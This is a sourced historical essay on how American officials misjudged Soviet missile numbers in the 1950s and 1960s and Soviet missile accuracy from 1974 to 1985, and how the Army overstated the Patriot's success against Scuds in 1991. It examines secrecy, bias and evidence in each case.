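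American analysts later concluded that they had missed a Soviet decision, made at some time in 1958, to deploy only a few of the first Soviet intercontinental missiles and wait for a better model. The first model flew well, but its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The analysts could tell from the flight tests that the missile worked, but not that Soviet leaders wanted only a few.

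### What each government hid

Soviet secrecy kept the evidence thin, and Soviet boasting made the problem worse. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that the country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In the 1960 estimate of Soviet missile capabilities published by the State Department, the agencies still thought that successful tests made Khrushchev's claim more credible, although the tests would have gone just as well if the factories were making very few missiles.

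The American government kept its own secrets from Congress and the public, including the U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956. In August 1958 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him about the Soviet missile programme. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but did not mention the plane or the radar in Turkey that watched Soviet tests. Eisenhower had also asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned that it had rested on a string of false assumptions. That finding, which Symington did not have, made the president sceptical of the missile gap.

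Symington's information came from Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile. The CIA had counted only six Soviet long-range tests, but in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for use. Lanphier reasonably doubted that the Soviet Union could be about to deploy 100 missiles after six tests. He insisted that there must have been more tests, but the CIA's count was right and the projection of 100 missiles was wrong.

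Publishing the U-2 photographs would probably not have settled the dispute because, as Bird and Bird point out, they did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. The planes covered too little ground, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. Critics could have seen from the photographs that the administration had some grounds for its calm, but publication would also have revealed the source of its information.

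Stoertz notes that the intelligence agencies did not publish their secret estimates, but that both defenders and critics of the administration used the conclusions in public. This let people compare the estimates with planned American forces, and the claim of a missile gap rested on that comparison. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 the new secretary, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do.

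This fairly described the change from the 1957 estimate to that of February 1960. To senators who had heard mainly the Air Force's figures, the administration seemed to have changed the method to get a better answer. A week later Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened a hearing by promising to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Senators and their counsel then questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA's director.

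Secrecy also kept information from experts. After 1958 the government stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. RAND's strategists had seen the figure of 500 missiles. To be careful, they checked whether their conclusions about the danger to American bombers still held if the Soviet Union attacked with only 150 or 250. They did not know that by 1960 some agencies expected about 50. Even within the government, the Air Force briefed senior officials on its list of suspected launch sites without giving the evidence to the committee responsible for checking it. Its chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to ask for the evidence in writing.

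### How photographs brought the number down

In August 1960 a Corona satellite, on the programme's fourteenth attempt, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The photographs were less detailed but covered far more ground. Coverage mattered more than detail because, to show that there were few launch sites, analysts had to look at nearly all the places where one could be.

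As more film came back, it showed that the suspected sites were either not missile bases or were at an early stage of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the missile force hardly existed. His report alone did not persuade the agencies, which in June still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. Photographs taken in June and July showed two missile complexes, and in early September the panel of outside experts concluded that no more than 25 launching pads were in operation.

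The agencies reported a "sharp downward revision" on 21 September, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Their new figure of 10 to 25 was still at least twice the true number. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap, published the main finding in The Washington Post.

### The same evidence and different answers

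British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, and their estimates of the Soviet intercontinental missile programme were more accurate. They did relatively poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles for most of the period, and new information in September 1961 strongly supported the American estimate of medium-range strength. Because of Soviet secrecy, analysts in both countries had to rely on assumptions, but they made different ones and were reluctant to revise them. Secrecy alone therefore does not explain why the Americans overestimated the intercontinental programme, since the British faced the same lack of evidence and did not make the same mistake.

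In Washington, forecasts tended to match budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Kaplan strongly emphasizes these interests and the ambitions of Democrats such as Symington, who was preparing to run for president in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that when analysts give a range, people can stress its highest or lowest number for political reasons.

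These interests explain the agencies' disagreement better than the error they all made. In February 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers, 35 times the real number, and the CIA had no missile force of its own to pay for. Suspicion about motives also did harm. When the Army and Navy cut their figure to about 50, by far the most accurate estimate, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took it seriously, partly because they thought the two services were trying to deny the Air Force its missiles.

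Stoertz concluded that the estimates had contributed to the scare but had not caused it. He blamed the shock of Sputnik and the Soviet missile tests, and the public comparisons with American plans. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the staff that produced the estimates, but the dates partly support him. On 30 September 1957, before Sputnik and before the estimate of 500 missiles, an Air Force panel warned that a Soviet missile attack could destroy most of America's nuclear strength by 1963. The alarm would probably have begun without the estimates. It might have faded sooner if the agencies had said publicly in 1958 that they did not know precisely how many missiles the Soviet Union had, as Kent wrote in his unpublished note of 1961.

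## American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, 1974–1985

Satellites settled the dispute over how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they could not show how accurate the missiles were. In 1985 American officials counted 308 of the missiles they called the SS-18 and 360 of the SS-19, and Soviet records opened after the Cold War give the same totals. Until that year, those officials thought the SS-19 was far more accurate than it was.

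Accuracy mattered more once the Soviet Union began deploying missiles in 1974 with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos. A missile with one warhead could destroy at most one silo, but a missile with ten could destroy several if the warheads landed close enough. The danger to Minuteman therefore depended heavily on the Soviet warheads' circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of them should fall.

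### Measuring a miss without knowing the target

Someone who sees where a test warhead lands can't tell how far it missed without knowing where the crew aimed. Analysts can instead judge the quality of the guidance system and calculate the misses it should produce. The missile's accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer adds up the readings to work out its position and velocity for steering. A tiny error when the engines stop can become a miss of hundreds of metres half an hour later. But this method requires assumptions about the instruments inside a Soviet missile.

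The disagreements this caused came out on 4 December 1975, when CIA officials met the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders. Howard Stoertz, who had reviewed the missile gap in 1968, by then led the work on estimates of Soviet strategic forces. According to the minutes, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record*, two board members, the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster, interrupted him just after he reached the subject of accuracy, and he never finished his prepared briefing.

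Foster complained that nobody knew the accuracy of even the SS-9, a missile of the previous generation. Albert Latter, a nuclear physicist formerly at RAND, had estimated it using a different method from the agencies' and reached a different answer. Stoertz replied that the most knowledgeable government analysts had examined and rejected Latter's method, but he conceded that information from remote sensors was very unlikely to refute that method. The analysts also could not combine the two methods, because they led to different conclusions.

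Teller told the board that the difference in accuracy had the same effect on hard targets as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead eight times as powerful can destroy a silo from twice as far away. Halving the CEP gives the attacker the same advantage, so Latter's CEP must have been about half the agencies' figure, although both sides were studying the same missile. The published minutes still leave out the agencies' figure.

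With so little evidence, the scientists turned to American experience. Teller wanted the agencies to ask Charles Stark Draper, the leading American designer of guidance systems, to guess how accurate Soviet missiles were. Foster could not see why the Soviet Union would need until 1982 to match the Minuteman II, and asked, "What have the Soviets been doing?" His question comes close to mirror-imaging, since it assumes that Soviet engineers were trying as hard as American ones to improve accuracy. Stoertz answered that Soviet missiles carried larger warheads, so they could threaten silos without matching American accuracy.

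Foster also argued that the agencies had a history of underestimating Soviet forces, including missile numbers in the 1960s. Another board member, Leo Cherne, said the country could not risk an "optimistic" error. Stoertz thought the agencies already leaned toward pessimism. They had assumed that Soviet engineers would fix the faults in their multiple-warhead systems and that within a few years deployed missiles would perform nearly as well as their design allowed.

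### The outside review

The board asked for an outside review, and in 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed. Three panels, together known as Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts. Two dealt with technical questions, including missile accuracy, and the third with Soviet objectives. The third panel described its task in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) as deciding "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies believed, and nobody asked for a panel to make the opposite case.

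The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), concluded that the choice of members for the panel on objectives had settled the outcome in advance. One committee member, Gary Hart, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. But the committee thought outside review was legitimate and that the technical panels had contributed constructively through a real exchange of views. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. It did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

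Soviet documents now make it possible to check American estimates of missile accuracy. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Before Team B, American intelligence agencies estimated that the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles had a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads should land, of about 470 metres. The agencies at first disputed Team B's conclusions, but their estimates after 1976 generally used about 400 metres. Kataev's papers put the CEP at 650 to 700 metres.

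The agencies therefore overstated Soviet missile accuracy before the review, and overstated it by more afterwards. Review by critics with the right clearance is not always enough to correct a secret estimate. The members of Team B had the clearance and the data, but the board that proposed the review and helped to choose the panels already believed that the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons.

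### A forecast that became an estimate

Podvig thinks the small change from 470 to 400 metres would have mattered little by itself. The larger change came from new Soviet tests. In the mid-1970s the agencies expected the next generation of missiles, due in the early 1980s, to have a CEP of about 280 metres. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. According to Podvig, American analysts apparently took these for the next-generation missiles and put their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. If so, the earlier forecast influenced how they interpreted the tests.

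The new versions were more accurate. Soviet engineers had concentrated on the guidance system and on the stage that releases the warheads, and Soviet planners put the resulting CEP at 350 to 430 metres, about two-fifths lower than the previous generation's. The American estimates fell by a similar proportion, so the analysts judged the improvement roughly right, and most of their error was already present in their estimate for the previous generation.

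The Soviet Union decided only in 1983 to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, and deployed them in 1988. Podvig argues that accuracy was not a high priority before then. Between 1978 and 1980, Soviet engineers flew a warhead that could steer itself by radar in its final approach, then shelved it. Meanwhile, the government spent heavily on mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could survive a nuclear attack. That spending is a plausible answer to Foster's question about what the Soviets had been doing.

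Podvig's figures also have limits. Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, whereas missiles fired at American silos would have flown 8,000 to 9,000. Misses usually grow with distance, so the CEP in a war would probably have been larger than Podvig's figures, and the American estimates further off.

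### What a few hundred metres meant for a silo

If misses follow a bell curve centred on the target, a silo survives one warhead with probability 0.5^((R/CEP)²), where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the warhead must land to destroy the silo. If two warheads do not affect each other, the silo's chance of surviving both is the square of that probability.

As an illustration, R is set here at 300 metres. With a CEP of 220 metres, each warhead has a 72 percent chance of destroying the silo, and an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos leaves about 76 intact. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chance falls to 32 percent and about 458 silos survive.

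A 1981 American estimate, quoted by Podvig, put the expected damage to a Minuteman silo from two warheads at 75 to 80 percent. If 85 percent of the missiles worked, as Podvig assumes in his own model, and their CEP was between 220 and 280 metres, this implies a lethal radius between 250 and 345 metres. The 300 metres used in the illustration therefore fits the assumptions that American analysts were using, but it is not a measurement of how strong the silos were.

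| Soviet missiles | American CEP estimate | CEP from Soviet records | Silos left of 1,000, American estimate | Silos left of 1,000, Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, before Team B | 470 m | 650–700 m | 568 | 744–775 |
| The same missiles, after Team B | 400 m | 650–700 m | 458 | 744–775 |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m | 76–204 | 361–509 |

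These totals hold only if every missile works. If 15 percent fail, the number of surviving silos rises from 76 to about 148 at a CEP of 220 metres, and from 458 to about 526 at 400 metres. The totals also leave out bias, the systematic shift in the point of impact that Richard Garwin thought nobody could calculate for an untried route. If the warheads scatter with a CEP of 220 metres around a point 300 metres to one side of each silo, about 400 silos survive instead of 76.

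The agencies' projections were more pessimistic than any of these figures. In an estimate completed in January 1979, they projected that by 1988 only about 17 of the 1,000 silos would survive an attack with two warheads on each. This required nearly perfect missiles, because if 15 percent of the warheads never arrived, both would fail to reach about 22 of the 1,000 silos, and more than 17 would survive even if the aim were perfect. By 1981 the agencies were projecting damage of about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig recalculated the threat using Soviet figures for accuracy and explosive power, and found that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability the agencies had reported ten years earlier.

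### The window of vulnerability

These estimates were the basis for a wider fear. The political scientist Warner Schilling, quoted by Podvig, wrote in 1981 that Americans often assumed the Soviet Union could soon, in theory, destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry just enough warheads to aim two at each American silo.

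American submarines and bombers would have survived such an attack. In a 1980 estimate, the agencies judged that these forces could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. People worried about the American silos answered that only the land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. Once those missiles were gone, they argued, a president could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. The president might therefore do nothing, and Soviet leaders who understood this could press their demands in a crisis without firing. The "window of vulnerability" was the period from the early 1980s, when the improved Soviet missiles would be in place, until the middle or end of the decade, when new American missiles would be ready.

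The United States also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which made this argument look stronger because it depended on how many missiles each side would have left after an attack. Some American estimates held that Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even 15,000 to 25,000. According to records Podvig found, the strongest could withstand 1,500, and in 1979 about 41 percent could withstand 150 or less. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet missiles would have been available after an American first strike, some 40 percent fewer than American intelligence believed.

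Fear of accurate Soviet missiles helped make the case for the MX, a new American missile accurate enough to attack Soviet silos. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger often cited the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 together when arguing for the MX, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985).

The estimates also affected arms control. American negotiators had concentrated on limiting the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. In 1977, when the SS-19 began to look dangerous too, the Carter administration became willing to accept a Soviet-proposed overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Walter Slocombe, a Defense Department official under Carter, described this change to the journalist Michael Gordon in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. The New York Times adds that the administration also gave up trying to limit the missiles'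 destructive power because the Soviets resisted. The overestimate of the SS-19's accuracy was therefore only one influence on the treaty's terms, but it did help change the American negotiators' approach.

### The 1985 revision

In July 1985 Gordon reported that the CIA had raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP by more than a third, to about 400 metres. At that accuracy, even two warheads would give an attacker little confidence of destroying a silo, and a State Department official said that the missile was "no longer a silo killer". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency kept to the old view and recorded its dissent in a footnote to the National Intelligence Estimate.

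The size of the correction is uncertain. Gordon's account implies an earlier estimate of about 300 metres, while the historian John Prados, cited by Podvig, gives a change from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles (about 220 to 390 metres). In both accounts, the corrected estimate is close to the 350 to 430 metres in the Soviet records. The CIA was therefore roughly right while the Soviet figures were still secret, though its correction came eight years after the tests began and six years after the missile entered service.

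Pentagon officials reasonably replied that the SS-18 was still accurate enough to threaten silos, and one told The New York Times that the SS-18 force alone carried about 3,000 warheads, or three for every Minuteman. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s*, the Director of Central Intelligence's April 1985 estimate, concluded in its key judgments that the Soviet Union had enough suitable warheads to attack every American silo. The agencies disagreed slightly about the SS-18, with one view putting the expected damage from two warheads at about 70 percent and the other at 80 to 85 percent.

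Both figures were probably too high. Kataev's papers give the improved SS-18 a CEP of 370 metres. By the same method as before, the expected damage from two warheads per silo is roughly 50 to 65 percent, depending on how many missiles failed and how much the SS-18's somewhat larger warheads extended the lethal radius. Thirty of the 308 missiles carried one very large warhead instead of ten, so the total number of warheads was nearer 2,800 than 3,000. But the official was right that numbers can make up for poor accuracy. Three warheads per silo would have left between a quarter and a third of the Minuteman force intact, if the first explosions did not destroy or deflect the warheads arriving later.

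The administration had argued that the United States needed the MX because Soviet warheads were accurate. Critics objected that such accuracy would make an MX in an ordinary silo an easy target. The revision weakened the administration's argument, but it could also be used to answer the critics. One administration official suggested that the less accurate SS-19 could help justify putting the MX in ordinary silos.

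Soviet secrecy made these mistakes possible, because the test results in Kataev's papers would have left American analysts little to argue about. But missing evidence can lead to errors in either direction, and these estimates overstated Soviet accuracy for a decade. In 1975 people with access to the secret data, including Cherne, openly argued that it was safer to overrate the Soviet Union than to underrate it. In 1985 the Pentagon's own intelligence agency dissented in favour of the more threatening figure while the Pentagon was asking Congress to pay for the MX. Analysts also liked to compare Soviet missiles with American ones, which raised their estimates because American engineers had made accuracy a priority.

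American secrecy probably did more to delay the correction. The public heard that the SS-19 could destroy silos, but not that experts could differ by a factor of two over a missile's accuracy with no way to settle it. A former national security official told The New York Times that the 1985 revision shook his confidence in American knowledge of Soviet activities, though the 1975 minutes would have given him good reason for doubt ten years earlier.

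### Whether anyone would have fired

Many specialists thought the argument put too much weight on accuracy. Leslie Gelb, then at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in an exchange of letters with Cockburn and Cockburn in The New York Review of Books that Soviet leaders would have to make a series of extremely difficult assumptions before attacking American missiles, and that accuracy was a very small part of one of them. They would also have to assume that hundreds of missiles would work at the same time on a route nobody had flown, and that the American president would neither launch the Minutemen before the warheads arrived nor use the submarines afterwards.

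The intelligence agencies largely agreed, even while they overestimated the missiles. The CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), notes for a meeting that December, said that for the next ten years the Soviet Union "almost certainly" could not prevent devastating retaliation. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (April 1986) gave much the same judgement. It added that Soviet leaders would lack high confidence in their forces and would probably avoid deliberately risking a direct clash, though it cited no specific evidence of how they saw their chances and said so. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft had already concluded in 1983 that a disarming attack was virtually impossible. The public argument about the window of vulnerability thus faded two years before the CIA corrected its figure for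 the SS-19.

This does not fully answer people who feared pressure in a crisis more than an actual attack. A rival might gain from an advantage that both sides believed in, whether or not it was real. Podvig doubts that such a theoretical capability could have produced political gains, but no such crisis happened, so this can't be tested. The argument was still going in 2024, when *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (Costlow, 2024) accused the physicist Frank von Hippel of serious errors of policy and strategy in an essay on the window of vulnerability.

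Later Soviet testimony mostly supports the sceptics. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons officials. Interviewees recalled that a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. A general who was at a 1972 exercise said that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and wanted his defence minister to assure him that it was only an exercise. But former officials had reasons to present themselves as peaceful, and the same interviews show that Soviet commanders kept open the option of striking first if they believed an American attack was imminent.

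According to the interviews, Soviet analysts also saw in satellite photographs that the American silos were relatively poorly protected and stood fairly close to one another and to their control centres. Americans feared that this weakness would tempt the Soviet Union to attack, but the Soviet high command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

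## Claims of success for American missile defence, 1984–1992

American analysts had to guess how accurate Soviet missiles were because the Soviet Union held the test results. The US Army did not have this problem with the Patriot, the missile that defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scuds in early 1991. Its radars and computers were American, and television crews filmed many of the interceptions. Even so, the Army first reported near-perfect success, then lowered its figure twice in thirteen months. Congressional analysts who saw the Army's secret files doubted even the lowest figure.

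### A target that broke up

The Army developed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. The version it sent to the Gulf, PAC-2, had a faster fuse and heavier fragments, intended to destroy an incoming warhead. The Army owned three PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By the end of January 1991, about 600 were in the region. Davis (1992) gave this last figure in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

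Iraqi engineers had doubled the range of the Soviet Scud to about 600 kilometres by lengthening its fuel tanks and fitting a much lighter warhead. The modified missile flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, while the Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet missiles flying at 5,200 to 5,900. The Army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, adjusted the software for the higher speed in less than a week. But the modified Scud tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so the warhead fell with a stream of debris behind it. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched were directed at debris or false targets.

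*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by an American Physical Society panel, describes how an interception was supposed to work. A ground radar tracked the Scud and the Patriot, and a computer steered the Patriot up the Scud's path. Close to the Scud, a small radar in the Patriot set off an explosive charge that threw out 50-gram pellets. The pellets were likely to destroy a warhead only within about 5 to 10 metres.

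The Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance. At six times the distance, about one thirty-sixth as many pellets would hit the target, because they spread out over an area. Crews could therefore get a "probable kill" signal for a miss. A Patriot that found no target blew itself up after a set delay, so people on the ground saw a flash in the sky whether or not it had hit anything.

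### What the Army counted

About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the Patriot system "engaged" about 44 of them, some 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The Pentagon used "engagement" to mean launching one or more Patriots at an incoming missile, whatever the result. The Army's success rate was the share of engagements that succeeded, so stopping a Scud with four Patriots counted the same as stopping it with one. Davis objected that the number of Patriots needed mattered in judging how well the system worked.

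The Army's definition of success also went beyond destroying the warhead. Hildreth (1992) described the Army's three scores in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service review. A "warhead kill" meant that the Patriot had made the warhead explode, burn or fail to go off. A "mission kill" meant that it had diverted the Scud and the defended area had suffered no significant damage. A "no kill" meant a full explosion on the ground with significant damage. Hildreth noted that these scores left no room for uncertainty and suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown".

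In the first public claims, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put the record at 33 out of 33, and President George Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* After the war, the official figures fell in steps. The table converts them into approximate numbers of Scuds, assuming 44 engagements.

| Assessment | Share of engagements | Scuds |
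|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991: successes | 96% | 42 |
| Army, May 1991: successes | 69% | 30 |
| Army, April 1992: successes | 59% | 26 |
| Army, April 1992: warhead kills claimed with high confidence | 25% | 11 |
| GAO, September 1992: strong evidence of a destroyed target | 9% | 4 |

The 59 percent figure combines claimed success rates of 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. The Army counted about 22 of the 26 successes as destroyed warheads. In the other four, it believed the Patriot had diverted the Scud or weakened its explosion. The Army gave the first of these figures after the war had ended, so the decline came entirely from reinterpreting the evidence.

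### A spreadsheet made from telephone calls

One of the two main documents behind the Army's claim of about 70 percent was a spreadsheet that an Army training command had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. GAO found cases in which crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. In others, the call notes described a diverted Scud, but the spreadsheet listed a destroyed warhead. The officer responsible told GAO that he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and had never intended it for assessing the Patriot.

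The other document was a draft report on ground damage. One engineer spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia in February and March 1991 and investigated about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after impact, and by then workers had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. A photograph in the draft that was supposed to show a disabled Scud warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

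If the engineer had found no damage from a warhead, the draft assumed that a Patriot had destroyed it. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended this kind of reasoning at a House hearing in April 1992. He argued that a Scud warhead carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so an impact in a city without such damage meant that the warhead had not exploded. The argument is good for Tel Aviv, where Israeli teams inspected the sites quickly, but much weaker for the Saudi desert. Hildreth found that about a fifth of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed could have fallen on open or thinly populated land. Scud warheads also sometimes failed on their own, and one landed in Israel without exploding before any Patriot was in place there.

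Hildreth concluded that when evidence was missing or contradictory, the Army tended to rely on whichever source suggested a kill. He told the hearing that the Army's 1991 data supported a claim of only one destroyed warhead. The Army announced its lower figure at the same hearing and said it no longer relied on the spreadsheet.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) then examined the engagements in which the Army had high confidence. It found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9 percent of all engagements. This evidence was either a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply and shedding debris after the interception. In another 16 percent the evidence was weaker, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close.

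The 9 percent is the share of Patriot engagements for which good evidence of success survived, though some people took it as the success rate. Patriots may have destroyed other warheads that nobody found. The House committee had doubts about even the best cases, but it acknowledged that the true success rate might be above 9 percent.

### The argument over the television tapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 with an article on damage in Israel, which was greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was too small to be statistically significant, but Postol argued that it was inconsistent with 96 percent success. He and George Lewis, also at MIT, then studied the tapes that news crews had shot during the war.

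News cameras filmed Patriot interceptions at 30 frames a second. At the height of a typical first interception, about 11 kilometres, a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames, far more than the 5 to 10 metres within which a Patriot was lethal. The tapes therefore could not prove a hit, but they could reveal a large miss. Postol and Lewis took the first frame that showed a Patriot's explosion and measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud, using the distance the Scud moved between frames as the unit. The Patriot could have exploded at any time since the previous frame, so the Scud might have moved up to one frame's distance between the explosion and the frame that showed it. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times that distance, which meant the true miss was at least twice that distance, or about 140 metres at that height.

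By this method, 24 of the 32 attempts on tape were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Postol and Lewis followed the object that came out of it and looked for an explosion on the ground. They scored 29 engagements in all, including some Scuds for which they had less complete film. They found 28 failures, no destroyed warheads and one doubtful case, in which the Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

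Raytheon and the Army held that news tapes could not show whether an engagement had succeeded. The physicist Peter Zimmerman, using charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared, told the House hearing that "television will always show the Patriot detonating behind the Scud". A successful interception would therefore look like a miss, because the Scud would have moved on before the camera took its next frame. Sullivan and colleagues agreed that this happens but found that it did not affect the result, because it can account for only the distance a Scud travels between frames, and the clear misses were at least three times that distance. Filming from an angle does not change this, because it shortens both distances on screen in the same proportion.

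Other experts told GAO that the tapes were too poor to support any conclusion and that editors might have spliced different engagements together. They also noted that the fireballs on tape looked more than 100 metres wide, while a photograph of a daytime test showed a burst of about 10 metres. GAO reported these opinions in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) and agreed that the tapes were unreliable, but it did not carry out a technical review of them. Splicing was a real risk, and Postol and Lewis used uncut tapes where they could. An Army study that dismissed the tapes had relied mostly on edited newscasts. The fireball's size mattered little because the method depended on its position.

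Zimmerman later raised a more serious doubt when he suggested that the bright object on the tapes might not be the warhead. Postol and Lewis responded by timing its fall. In the cases they measured, the object took about 12 seconds on average to reach the ground, roughly as long as a warhead would take, whereas an empty fuel tank would have taken 25 to 50 seconds. In nine of the ten cases where a camera followed the object to the ground, a flash appeared there, and in the tenth the Army recovered an unexploded warhead. One of the six members of the physicists' panel still had reservations about the identification but supported the overall conclusions on the value of the tapes.

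The panel showed that the two sets of scores could not both be right, though it did not measure the tapes itself. The Army counted 18 failures in all 44 engagements, fewer than Postol and Lewis found in the 29 they scored. The panel then kept only the 19 failures for which there was a flash or extensive damage on the ground. That was still more than the Army's total, even if all of the other 25 engagements were successes.

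In 1993, Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its military chief of staff, said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the Army's figure of 40 percent implies about six. The tapes, the Israeli findings and the congressional reviews have different weaknesses, and together they make it very likely that the Patriot destroyed few warheads.

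The House committee concluded that administration and Raytheon representatives had misled the public and Congress with definitive statements about the Patriot's success. It thought that many of the speakers, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably did not know the claims were false. According to Hildreth, the belief in the Patriot's success helped justify larger budgets for the Patriot and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

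### Secret data and missing data

The Army classified its scores and almost all the evidence behind them, but much of the evidence that would have settled the matter was never recorded. Crews did not normally run recorders on the Patriot's control units, apparently for fear that the devices would cause a malfunction. To save any radar data, an operator had to press a button to print it during an attack. Hildreth found such data for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills.

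Missing records obscured the Patriot's performance more than classification did. Analysts from GAO and the Congressional Research Service read the secret files and still could not say how many Scuds the Patriot had destroyed. Publishing everything in March 1991 would not have revealed the true success rate, but it would have shown how little evidence supported the claimed 96 percent. The Army briefed congressional staff on its evidence in January and February 1992, and by April it had lowered its claim and dropped the spreadsheet. Patriot officials said they had noticed the weaknesses themselves, so outside scrutiny may not have been the only reason for the change.

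Classification also prolonged the dispute over the tapes. The Army did not release its score for each Scud, so outsiders could not compare the scores with the tapes. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do a joint study of the tapes and the secret data. The Pentagon declined, saying that another review would add little.

Neither kind of gap explains why the Army's errors all favoured the Army. With so little data, a neutral analyst would have scored many engagements as unknown. But the Patriot programme office carried out the assessment with Raytheon's help, and by April 1992 the Army had paid the company $520,000 for its analysis. Sullivan and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect impartial judgement from organisations with so much at stake. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had also made many overstated or unverifiable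 claims about other weapons in the same war, including the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Tomahawk missile.

Better records could also have helped the crews. A few Israeli units attached recorders late in the war, but units in Saudi Arabia did not. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran after a software fault made the Patriot battery search the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the error grew as the computer ran, and that the battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours. Two weeks before the strike, Army officials had received Israeli data that showed the system losing accuracy.

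### The Homing Overlay Experiment

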